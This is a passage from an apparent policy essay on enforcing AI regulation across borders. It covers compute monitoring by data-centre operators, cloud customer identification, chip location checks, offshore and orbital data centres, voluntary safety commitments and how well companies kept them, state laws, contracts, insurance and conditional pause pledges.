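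Duties on data centre operators work least well when the operator is also the AI developer. Google and Meta, for example, train models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't escape these duties by calling its use internal, which seems right as a matter of law. But each company would then be reporting on itself, and a regulator would need its own inspectors to check the reports.

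### What an operator can see without reading customers' data

An operator can use its own invoices to estimate the size of a customer's training run. In the example, 20,000 chips for 150 days is 72 million chip-hours, enough for about 10²⁶ operations at 40% of the chips' peak speed. At full speed, which real training runs don't reach, the total would be about 2.5 × 10²⁶, so the developer can't have done a larger training run on those chips. The customer can hardly falsify this figure, because the operator controls the machines.

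Data centre operators can often tell whether a developer trained one large model, trained twenty small ones or ran a chatbot, which the invoice doesn't show. They can use measurements they already take to keep their machines working, such as power use and network traffic. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with each other in regular patterns. They send little to the internet, whereas a chatbot constantly receives questions and sends answers.

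Software can learn to recognise these patterns. On a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, one program identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model was running. Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may still be too high. Suppose operators check 2,000 large jobs a year, of which 20 are training runs that the law covers. A program with 95% accuracy would flag 19 of them, but it would also flag 99 other jobs, so more than four out of five flags would be wrong. Operators could reduce the errors by first ruling out customers with too few chips for such a run and then asking the rest for an explanation.

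A developer could also try to hide a training run by doing a quarter of it with each of four operators, carrying the partly trained weights from one to the next. Each operator would see only 18 million chip-hours, well below the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want operators to measure the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer using 20,000 linked chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in five months, so an operator measuring the rate could spot a run of that size even if the customer left after five weeks. A regulator could also add up reports from all four operators, but only if they were in countries that shared the information.

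None of these measurements shows whether a developer tested its model for dangerous abilities, or what data it used. Confidential computing may eventually help. The chip runs a job in a sealed area of its hardware and signs a statement about it, such as "this test ran on this model", without revealing the model. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose, and Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, still considers it an incomplete way to protect data, especially in large-scale training. For now, an operator can help enforce rules about the amount of computing much better than rules about safety.

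### The American proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making some of these duties legally binding. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes the original problem, which was that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack someone and quickly move to other servers. They can also rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are.

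The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, reproduced in AGORA, would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and make their foreign resellers do the same. Before opening an account, a company would collect the customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and phone number, and the names of its beneficial owners, meaning people who own at least 25% of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. The company would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed, and would need procedures for refusing or closing accounts when it couldn't establish who was behind them.

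Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers whose transactions could let them train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The commerce secretary could have ordered companies to restrict or refuse accounts, but only after finding that a foreign person, or many people in a country, had been using or supplying American cloud services for malicious activity. As Heim and colleagues point out, this would have given the government no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a dangerous model that nobody had misused yet. The rule also exempted American customers, who include most of the leading developers.

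Industry raised several objections. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that the definition of a cloud service was broad enough to include proxy services and companies that look up domain names. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group, argued that the proposal ignored "market realities" about which companies have access to customer information. Other commenters thought that skilled hackers would get around the identity checks and that honest foreign customers would move to non-American clouds. The objection about hackers is weaker for AI training, because someone who needs 20,000 chips for months can't keep opening small accounts under false names.

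AGORA still listed the rule as proposed when it collected the text in March 2025, and there were no reports of a final version by early December 2026. The part about AI training has lost much of its basis because it came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The identity checks would be easier to revive because they come mostly from an order that Trump himself signed in January 2021. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies only to computing for companies from China and other embargoed places, as Morrison Foerster explains, and doesn't create a general duty to identify customers.

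### What a chip's location can prove

A government that relies on operators needs to know where the chips are. A chip can help prove its location if its manufacturer has built in a secret key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, this time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

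Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in an optical fibre and 300 in empty space. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the signal had at most 2 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 600 kilometres even at the speed of light in empty space. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

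A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because a congested network can also delay a chip in Johor. An owner could also cheat by extracting the key and leaving a device in Johor to answer in the chip's place, so the check depends on how well the key is protected. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software that data centres could choose to install. An optional check does little to stop smugglers, so the proposed Chip Security Act would make location verification compulsory.

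Even a perfect location check wouldn't reveal who was using the chip. Chips in Johor rented by a developer in Shenzhen would pass every time. Location checks are therefore useful against smuggling, but a government worried about remote use has to rely on the operator's knowledge of its customers.

### Local hosting under foreign owners

Many governments want data centres on their own territory, and some have local-hosting rules, which require companies to keep certain data, or run certain services, on computers inside the country. Russia has required this for its citizens' personal data since 2015 and blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying.

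Authorities can inspect, seize or unplug a server in their own country. In 2018, Apple moved its Chinese users' iCloud accounts, and the keys to decrypt them, to data centres in China run by a state-owned company. Chinese authorities could then demand the data under Chinese law instead of asking an American court for help. This gave the government more control, which many of the users had good reason not to want.

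Territory brings less control when the operator is foreign. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. They recorded who operated each one:

| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
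|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country, if not China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another country | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than one in five of the projects but almost half of the total by value, so they tended to run the biggest ones. The chips were American designs in every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could identify them. A country could pay for a "sovereign" data centre and still depend on the United States for both its operator and its chip designs.

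Richardson and colleagues combine their figure with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the other 46%, the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the total. This number is very rough, because the 54% comes from a count of very large data centres and they use investment as a stand-in for computing power. Their data ends in 2024 and includes little about China, so 76% may be too high. It could also be too low, because American companies had about 75% of the investment with a known operator. If they had the same share of the investment with no known operator, the total would be about 89%.

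A country can claim jurisdiction over a data centre without controlling the AI services hosted there. Suppose Kenya required AI companies to host their chatbots locally, and an American developer rented space in a Nairobi data centre run by Microsoft. Kenya could cut the power or arrest the manager. The United States could order Microsoft to hand over records or stop serving a customer. Only the developer could change how the chatbot behaved. Kenya could try to make it do so by threatening to close the service, but it could make much the same threat without local hosting, by threatening to block the website. Local hosting mainly adds physical evidence and some people to question, which would help an investigation but may not justify the cost of a data centre.

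### American orders for data

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, lets American authorities demand electronic records from American technology companies wherever the companies store them. It ended a dispute over a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. The Act applies to records in a company's possession, custody or control, so it can also cover a foreign company if American courts have jurisdiction over it. This is why Microsoft France's general counsel couldn't promise the French Senate that American authorities would not obtain French data. Chavez notes that Microsoft disclosed in its report for the second half of 2025 that it had handed over a European business customer's content.

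A customer can encrypt stored files and keep the key, so the cloud company can hand over only scrambled data. This is harder with AI services, because a model has to read a question to answer it.

The Act also lets the United States make agreements that allow foreign authorities to send orders directly to American companies. The UK and Australia have such agreements. The British one covers only serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, so police investigating a lesser offence involving deepfakes would still need voluntary help or the slower treaty route. These agreements give governments access to evidence about an AI company's users, but no power over what the company's model does.

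International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable on 23 November telling diplomats to challenge foreign rules that keep data from American authorities or could exclude American companies from government contracts. The diplomats have until 19 December to raise the matter with their host governments.

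### Cut-offs and the International Criminal Court

The United States can also make American companies stop serving someone. In 2025 it sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan then reportedly lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. According to Chavez, Microsoft later corrected this testimony, after reports that it had warned the court that it would lose the service entirely unless it disconnected Khan.

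Being in the Netherlands didn't protect the court, because the sanctions bound Microsoft. A European email company with no American business would have been in a better position, though it might still have worried about its American bank or software suppliers.

A cut-off can also affect every user at once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a report that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic thought the flaw was narrow and fixable, but it complied by disabling the models for everybody. The government soon reversed the order. The episode shows that the US government can quickly bind an American AI company where other governments can't, and that it may act without consulting anyone who depends on the service.

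In June, the European Commission responded to both kinds of power by proposing the Cloud and AI Development Act. The Act would sort cloud and AI services into four levels, from those that merely run on computers in the EU to those whose whole supply chain is free of foreign interference. Public bodies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive work. Chavez argues that this would achieve little for its cost, because a European-owned service may still use American chips, software or models. He would rather have the United States bind itself to give allies notice before a cut-off, exempt essential services, and ask foreign public bodies directly for their data.

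Chavez is right that ownership alone doesn't remove the dependence, but it can delay the effect of a cut-off. A European operator with its own Nvidia chips and a copy of an open-weight model could keep running the model for years after losing American support, whereas a model on its American developer's servers can stop the same day. American promises would be cheaper, but a later president could withdraw them unless Congress put them into law, as Chavez recommends.

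### Data embassies

A host state can also agree by treaty to limit its power over a data centre. Estonia, which runs most of its public services online and worries about a Russian attack, keeps copies of important government databases in Luxembourg. Under an agreement the two countries signed in 2017, Luxembourg's authorities can't enter the premises without Estonia's permission, and the equipment and data are immune from search and seizure. People call this a data embassy. Monaco later made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg.

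The treaty binds only the states that sign it. If an American company ran the servers and held the keys, the CLOUD Act could still apply to that company. Estonia's arrangement is safer because its servers are in a data centre owned by Luxembourg's government.

If states gave private AI companies the same immunity, the enforcement gap would widen, because the host's regulators couldn't enter the building. But a treaty can also narrow the gap. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let some data centres on its territory operate under another country's law, with Saudi courts helping to carry out that country's orders. If Italy had such an agreement with Malaysia, an Italian order could lawfully apply to servers in Malaysia. A host would probably offer this only for customers it wanted to attract, so such an agreement wouldn't help much against a company that had chosen the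 host to avoid Italian law.

### Ships and platforms

There is no host state to make such a treaty with when a data centre is outside every country's territory. In late 2023 Del Complex, an art project presented as a firm, advertised AI data centres on barges in international waters, which it claimed would be beyond the reach of regulators. The law would apply to a real barge of this kind much as it does to any other vessel.

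Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship sails under the flag of the state that registers it, and that state normally has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas. Article 94 requires the flag state to exercise this jurisdiction effectively. Some owners choose flags of convenience for their lenient supervision, though ports can inspect visiting ships. Sailing without a flag would be worse for the owner, because any country's warship may board a ship it reasonably suspects of having no nationality.

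A coastal state's powers over a data centre at sea also depend on its distance from the coast. The state has sovereignty over the sea up to 12 nautical miles out, subject mainly to foreign ships' right to pass through. Up to 200 nautical miles out, it has the exclusive right to authorise and regulate artificial islands and platforms built for economic purposes. A company would therefore need Portugal's permission to put a data centre on a platform 100 miles off Lisbon. A moving ship in the same place would mostly be under its flag state's law, though whether this also holds for a ship anchored there for years is open to argument.

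A ship also needs supplies. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 20,000 H100s use 30 megawatts. A marine diesel engine burns roughly 200 grams of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so the ship would need about 144 tonnes of fuel a day, delivered from some country's port. Its owners would also need replacement chips, a crew and an internet connection that came ashore somewhere.

European governments used this dependence against pirate radio stations in the 1960s. The stations broadcast to Britain from ships and old sea forts outside its waters, where police couldn't board them. In 1967 Parliament made it a crime for British people to work for the stations, supply them or buy advertising on them. Most closed, but Radio Caroline kept broadcasting for a while with supplies from the Netherlands, which hadn't yet passed such a law.

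Article 109 of the Law of the Sea Convention lets any state where people can receive an unauthorised broadcast from a ship prosecute those responsible, and some of these states may also board the ship. The article wouldn't cover a chatbot, which isn't a radio or television broadcast. States could agree on a similar rule for AI services, but they probably wouldn't do so before someone ran a dangerous one from a ship.

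### HavenCo on Sealand

One of the old sea forts, a wartime gun platform about seven miles off Suffolk, later housed a data centre. Roy Bates, a pirate broadcaster, occupied the platform and in 1967 declared it the independent Principality of Sealand. The next year an English court dismissed a firearms case against his family because the platform was outside British waters, which then extended only three miles. No country has recognised Sealand, and in 1987 Britain extended its waters to 12 miles, which put the platform inside them.

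In 2000 a group of entrepreneurs opened HavenCo there. They offered to host nearly anything that customers' own governments disliked, except child abuse images, spam and hacking. HavenCo attracted enormous publicity but only about a dozen customers, most of them online casinos. One of its founders, Ryan Lackey, left in 2002, and the company had disappeared by 2008.

HavenCo ran into trouble without Britain having to raid the platform. It depended on a poor internet connection to the mainland, and all its supplies had to arrive by boat or helicopter. Casinos could get a licence and better service from an ordinary country with lenient gambling laws. Sealand's ruling family also restricted what HavenCo could host. It rejected a plan for a film-streaming business that might infringe copyright, apparently because it didn't want trouble with Britain. The family eventually took over the company,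 and Sealand had no independent court that could protect HavenCo.

A small web server could run on a platform like that, but an AI developer would need far more power and a much better connection, and would have more money at stake if its host changed the rules.

### Data centres in orbit

Satellites get plenty of sunlight and don't need land, so several companies want to run AI chips on them. A Chinese project put 12 computing satellites into orbit in May 2025. Starcloud, an American startup, launched a satellite with one H100 that November and used it to run a small Google model and train a tiny model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, which one H100 would need about 800 years to do at 40% of its peak speed. Google plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027, and SpaceX asked the US government in January 2026 for permission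 to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

These plans are still a long way from a data centre that could train a leading model. Solar panels in orbit produce about 300 watts per square metre, so supplying the 30 megawatts that 20,000 H100s need would take about 100,000 square metres of panels, or 14 football pitches. Engineers would also have to get rid of the heat without air or water. They could spread the chips over many satellites, but would then have to link them closely enough to train one model.

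No country may claim territory in space, but the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 connects every satellite to a state. Article VIII gives the state that registers a satellite "jurisdiction and control" over it. Article VI makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space, and requires the appropriate state to authorise and continually supervise those companies.

Suppose a Luxembourg company launches an AI satellite from Florida. Only a launching state can register it, meaning a state that launches the satellite, procures its launch or provides the launch site. The United States qualifies, and Luxembourg may too. If both do, they would have to agree on which of them registers it. If Luxembourg registered it, it could attach conditions to the company's licence, such as identifying customers and suspending them on a lawful order. It could also order the company's ground staff to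 switch the satellite off.

Some governments may supervise only lightly. The United States licenses launches and radio use, but it has long lacked a clear authority over new kinds of business in orbit. A company might also look for a lenient country to register its satellites, as shipowners do. But it would still depend on others:

| What the facility needs | Who has power over it at sea | Who has power over it in orbit |
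|---|---|---|
| Registration | Flag state | State of registry |
| Owners and staff | States where the company is registered and its people live | The same |
| Transport | States whose ports supply fuel and parts | State where the rocket takes off, and the launch company's home state |
| Connection | States where its cables or satellite links reach land | States that license its radio use or host its ground stations |
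| Advanced chips | United States, through export controls | The same |
| Customers | States where they live and pay | The same |

American export rules don't count launching something into space as an export. But a company needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a launch site in China, and selling a satellite already in orbit to a Chinese buyer counts as an export.

For Italy, a chatbot on a satellite owned by a Singapore company would pose much the same problem as one hosted in Malaysia. But no inspector could visit the satellite to count its chips or read its electricity meter. The licensing state would have to count the chips before launch and then rely on the owner's records. It could still estimate the satellite's maximum power without the owner's help, because a satellite can't use more power than its solar panels produce, and astronomers can estimate the size of large panels with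 a telescope. A satellite with 1,000 square metres of panels could run only about 200 H100s.

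## Turning company commitments into enforceable duties

If a Singapore company promises to test every model before release, the promise applies to its models in Malaysia, in orbit and anywhere else it operates. Such a promise can also cover models that the company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act may miss. No Italian law covers a company's models across so many places as easily. But Italy can't enforce the promise, and the company can usually change it at any time.

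Voluntary commitments can influence later law. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a document that explains how a company will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and that legislators in California, New York and the EU built on them.

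### Seoul, Brussels and Paris

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to decide what level of severe risk would be intolerable and to publish a framework for staying below it. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies, including Nvidia and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025.

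The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but providers must obey the AI Act whether or not they sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, which reduces their paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

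The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was agreed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Companies that signed it promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

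| | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU Code (2025) | Paris Call (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, later 20 | 21 companies, plus xAI for one chapter | Nine or ten companies and six to nine states, depending on the list |
| Main promises | Publish a safety framework, and stop if severe risks stay too high | Document models, respect copyright and manage systemic risks | Disclose risks, build shutdown mechanisms and share warnings |
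| Deadline | The Paris summit of February 2025 | The AI Act's dates, and 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents | None |
| Who checks | Mostly the company itself | The EU's AI Office | Outside evaluators, where the company finds it appropriate |
| Penalty | None | None under the Code, but fines for breaking the Act | None |

Official lists of who endorsed the Paris Call differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The statement was still open to new endorsements, which explains the extra states. Sakana's absence may be a clerical error, but a company's promise would be hard to enforce if two governments disagreed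 about whether the company had made it.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, the Code and the Paris Call. Google signed all but the Paris Call. Meta signed only the Seoul commitments, and said of the Code that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). xAI signed the Seoul commitments but accepted only the Code's chapter on safety and security. It called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba signed none of the three, but both have signed a separate set of Chinese commitments.

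Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, which could have made the Call easier to enforce, but the text doesn't define a competent authority. Canada might argue that the promise includes Canadian standards, and an American company could reply that it meant only American ones.

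### How well companies keep their promises

The most detailed study covers an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 and that Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its model to find weaknesses. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

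The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. A company with excellent security has a good reason not to describe it. The scoring could also be too generous, since companies with no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Without a comparison group of companies that had promised nothing, the study can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour.

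It's easier to check whether the Seoul signatories published their frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 of the 20 had done so by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Some of the other eight may not have had a frontier model to write about, but Mistral and Z.ai build advanced models, and neither had published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

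A published framework may not commit a company to much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. They concede that low scores are natural for a young industry. More seriously, they found that many commitments are too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them, which means no court could enforce them.

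The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns. Mistral objects that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. Even allowing for that, signatures seem to predict little about a company's grade. Mistral had signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code and came last, just below DeepSeek, which had signed neither.

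### Pledges that companies weakened

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would pause development if a model was about to become more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing safeguards against helping people make chemical or biological weapons. But it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Those recommendations include security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the weights of its most capable models.

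The Future of Life Institute found similar retreats at other companies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Google DeepMind has effectively voided an earlier commitment to pause, and Meta has weakened its own.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change at first but came to think it better than keeping a pledge the company wouldn't follow. A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since doing so could force a pause. In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguards if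 it can do so at a similar cost.

Their argument is persuasive about honesty, but it doesn't help anyone who had relied on the old pledge. All four companies had also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't reduce enough, which is a stronger promise than pausing only if rivals do the same. But they may not have broken the Seoul commitments, because the text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why.

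### Laws against false statements

Consumer law can turn some promises into duties without new legislation. Under EU law, a company can be guilty of misleading customers if it tells them it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in it. The commitment has to be firm and verifiable, and the breach has to be likely to affect a customer's decision. A promise to support outside testing "where appropriate" would be too vague to qualify, but a promise to publish test results within 30 days of each release would have a much better chance. National consumer authorities enforce the rule, including the Italian authority that got DeepSeek to add its warnings.

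In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the commission accused it of violating a 2012 order about its privacy promises.

Investors can also sue a company that misled them about something important. Anthropic's planned share sale will therefore make exaggerating its safety work riskier. But American courts often dismiss lawsuits over vaguely optimistic statements, so a lawyer may advise a company to make its safety promises vaguer.

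All of these laws punish false statements, and a company that openly withdraws a pledge hasn't made one.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It also bars them from making materially false statements about whether they are complying with the framework. Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes, so the bad publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

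New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The institute also cites an Illinois measure, SB 315, which would make large developers pay for an independent audit every year.

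SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the developer, which can withdraw a commitment if it does so openly. Suppose a developer's framework requires a test for biological weapons risks before every release, but the developer skips the test because a rival is about to launch a better model. The attorney general can seek a penalty because the developer broke its own framework. But if the developer had first removed the test from the framework, it would only have had to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

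A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legally required plan. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. There are innocent reasons for this, since the policy covers things the laws don't. But the attorney general may be able to enforce only the less demanding document. Legislators could reduce both problems by setting minimum safeguards and requiring, say, 90 days' notice before a company weakens its plan.

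SB 53 can also benefit people abroad, but no foreign regulator can enforce it, and California, like Ofcom, would have trouble collecting penalties from a developer with no local assets.

### Contracts

A contract can be easier to enforce against a foreign company than a fine. Suppose the Italian health service pays a provider in Singapore €10 million a year for a medical chatbot. The contract requires the provider to have an outside laboratory test each new model before release, and to pay €2 million if it skips a test. Disputes go to arbitration.

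If the provider breaks the promise and refuses to pay, the health service can ask a court in Singapore to enforce an arbitration award. The New York Convention of 1958 generally requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce such awards. The Singapore court would probably not enforce an Italian fine of €2 million. The health service must keep the agreed payment in proportion to its interest in the tests, because courts and arbitrators may reduce a payment that looks like punishment.

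A defence ministry can use its buying power to insist on fewer limits, just as a health service can use it to insist on tests. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon after refusing its demand for unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, because the company was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Cloud companies and investors can also write safety terms into their contracts. A cloud company could reserve the right to suspend a developer that ignores its own published framework, and an investor could withhold the next payment until an auditor has reported. Both usually make more money if the developer grows quickly, so they may choose not to enforce the terms. One solution is to let someone else enforce them. English law, for example, allows the parties to a contract to give an outsider the right to enforce it, and they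 could choose a safety regulator.

### Insurance and permissions

An insurer can enforce a developer's promise by making it a condition of cover. If testing costs a developer $25 million a year and reduces its premium from $100 million to $40 million, the developer saves $35 million by testing. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident causes $1 billion of damage or $100 billion. The largest developers can also afford to go uninsured, and may do so unless a law requires insurance.

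Shipping law has a useful precedent for offshore companies. Countries that belong to the main convention on oil pollution must require large tankers entering their ports to carry insurance, whatever flag the tankers fly. Victims can then sue the insurer directly. A government could similarly require any AI provider serving its residents to have an insurer with local assets. Victims could then collect from the insurer, but regulators might not be able to, since insurance often doesn't cover fines. The government would also need a way to exclude uninsured providers, as a port can turn away an uninsured tanker.

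A promise can also become a condition of a licence, as in the hypothetical case of the Johor data centre. OpenAI accepted similar conditions in October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose a change to its corporate structure. Among other things, it agreed that its safety committee would be able to halt the release of a model. Neither state needed a new AI law to secure this agreement. But they had the power to do so only because OpenAI was a Delaware company based in California, and the agreement does not bind its competitors.

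### A pledge that waits for others

Another kind of promise could address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. A company could pledge to accept a limit that starts only when companies with, say, 90% of the chips used to train the most capable models have made the same pledge.

In the two-company game, a company that held back while its rival raced got 0, whereas each got 1 if both raced. With a conditional pledge that needs both companies, nobody ends up with 0:

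| | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Company signs** | The limit starts, and each gets 3 | Both race, and each gets 1 |
| **Company refuses** | Both race, and each gets 1 | Both race, and each gets 1 |

A company loses nothing by signing if its rival refuses, and gains 2 if its rival signs.

With more companies, the threshold matters a lot. Suppose A, B, C and D have 35%, 25%, 20% and 10% of frontier compute, and an offshore developer, E, has the other 10% and won't sign. At a threshold of 90%, the limit starts only if A, B, C and D all sign, so none of them can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. At 80%, A, B and C would be enough, and D might do better by refusing. At 95%, E could block the limit alone.

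Some of Anthropic's commitments already apply only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. But the Future of Life Institute notes that the companies' calls for a coordinated pause don't define what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide. A conditional pledge would have to specify all three and name someone to count the companies' AI chips.

The companies would also need a reason to keep the pledge, because in the game a company that races while its rival holds back gets 4 instead of 3. They could make the pledge a contract and each deposit money with a trustee. If an arbitrator found that a company had cheated, the trustee would pay that company's deposit to the others. The deposit would have to exceed what a company expected to gain by cheating.

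### Holdouts and competition law

E could still defeat the pledge after it starts. Suppose the pledge requires a company to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and E is a year behind. If E develops models at the same pace as the others but without waiting, it catches up after four of their waits. The others could reserve the right to leave once E is within six months of them, but that would happen after only two waits.

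E might also have more chips than anyone knows. If it had three times its reported number, the other four would have only 75% of the real total, and the limit would have started too early. Data centre records could reveal rented chips, but smuggled chips in E's own buildings would be much harder to count.

Competition law is a problem even if every developer is willing to sign. Four companies with 90% of an industry's main resource would be agreeing to delay their products, which looks a lot like a cartel. A company can lawfully decide to slow down on its own. Making its commitment conditional on the others' commitments removes the fear of acting alone, but it also makes the coordination obvious.

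Good intentions may not be a defence to an antitrust claim in the United States. In 1978 a professional society defended its rule against engineers competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. European competition law is more flexible. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because customers would save on electricity. AI companies could argue that their customers also benefit from safer models, but that benefit would be harder to measure.

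Sharing information about dangers probably carries less legal risk than agreeing on delays. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already agreed to tell each other about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. Their industry group announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but didn't say which companies or incidents were involved.

The case of the London reinsurers suggests that signing the pledge offshore wouldn't avoid the problem. Congress could exempt the pledge from American law, but the European Commission and China's competition regulator could still object. The companies would need several governments to approve the same pledge.

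## Agreements between states to close the gap

Italy can't enforce a ruling against an AI company in Singapore by itself, but Singapore can agree by treaty to enforce it. States can agree to share evidence, enforce each other's decisions and adopt a common minimum standard. They can also refuse to trade with countries that don't join.

### Sharing evidence and collecting fines

Tax authorities have had the most success with sharing evidence. More than 100 countries now automatically share information about bank accounts held by each other's residents. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group, estimated in 2023 that this had cut offshore tax evasion by about two-thirds in less than ten years. An equivalent for AI might require Malaysia to tell Italy whenever a data centre in Johor hosted a large model that served Italians.

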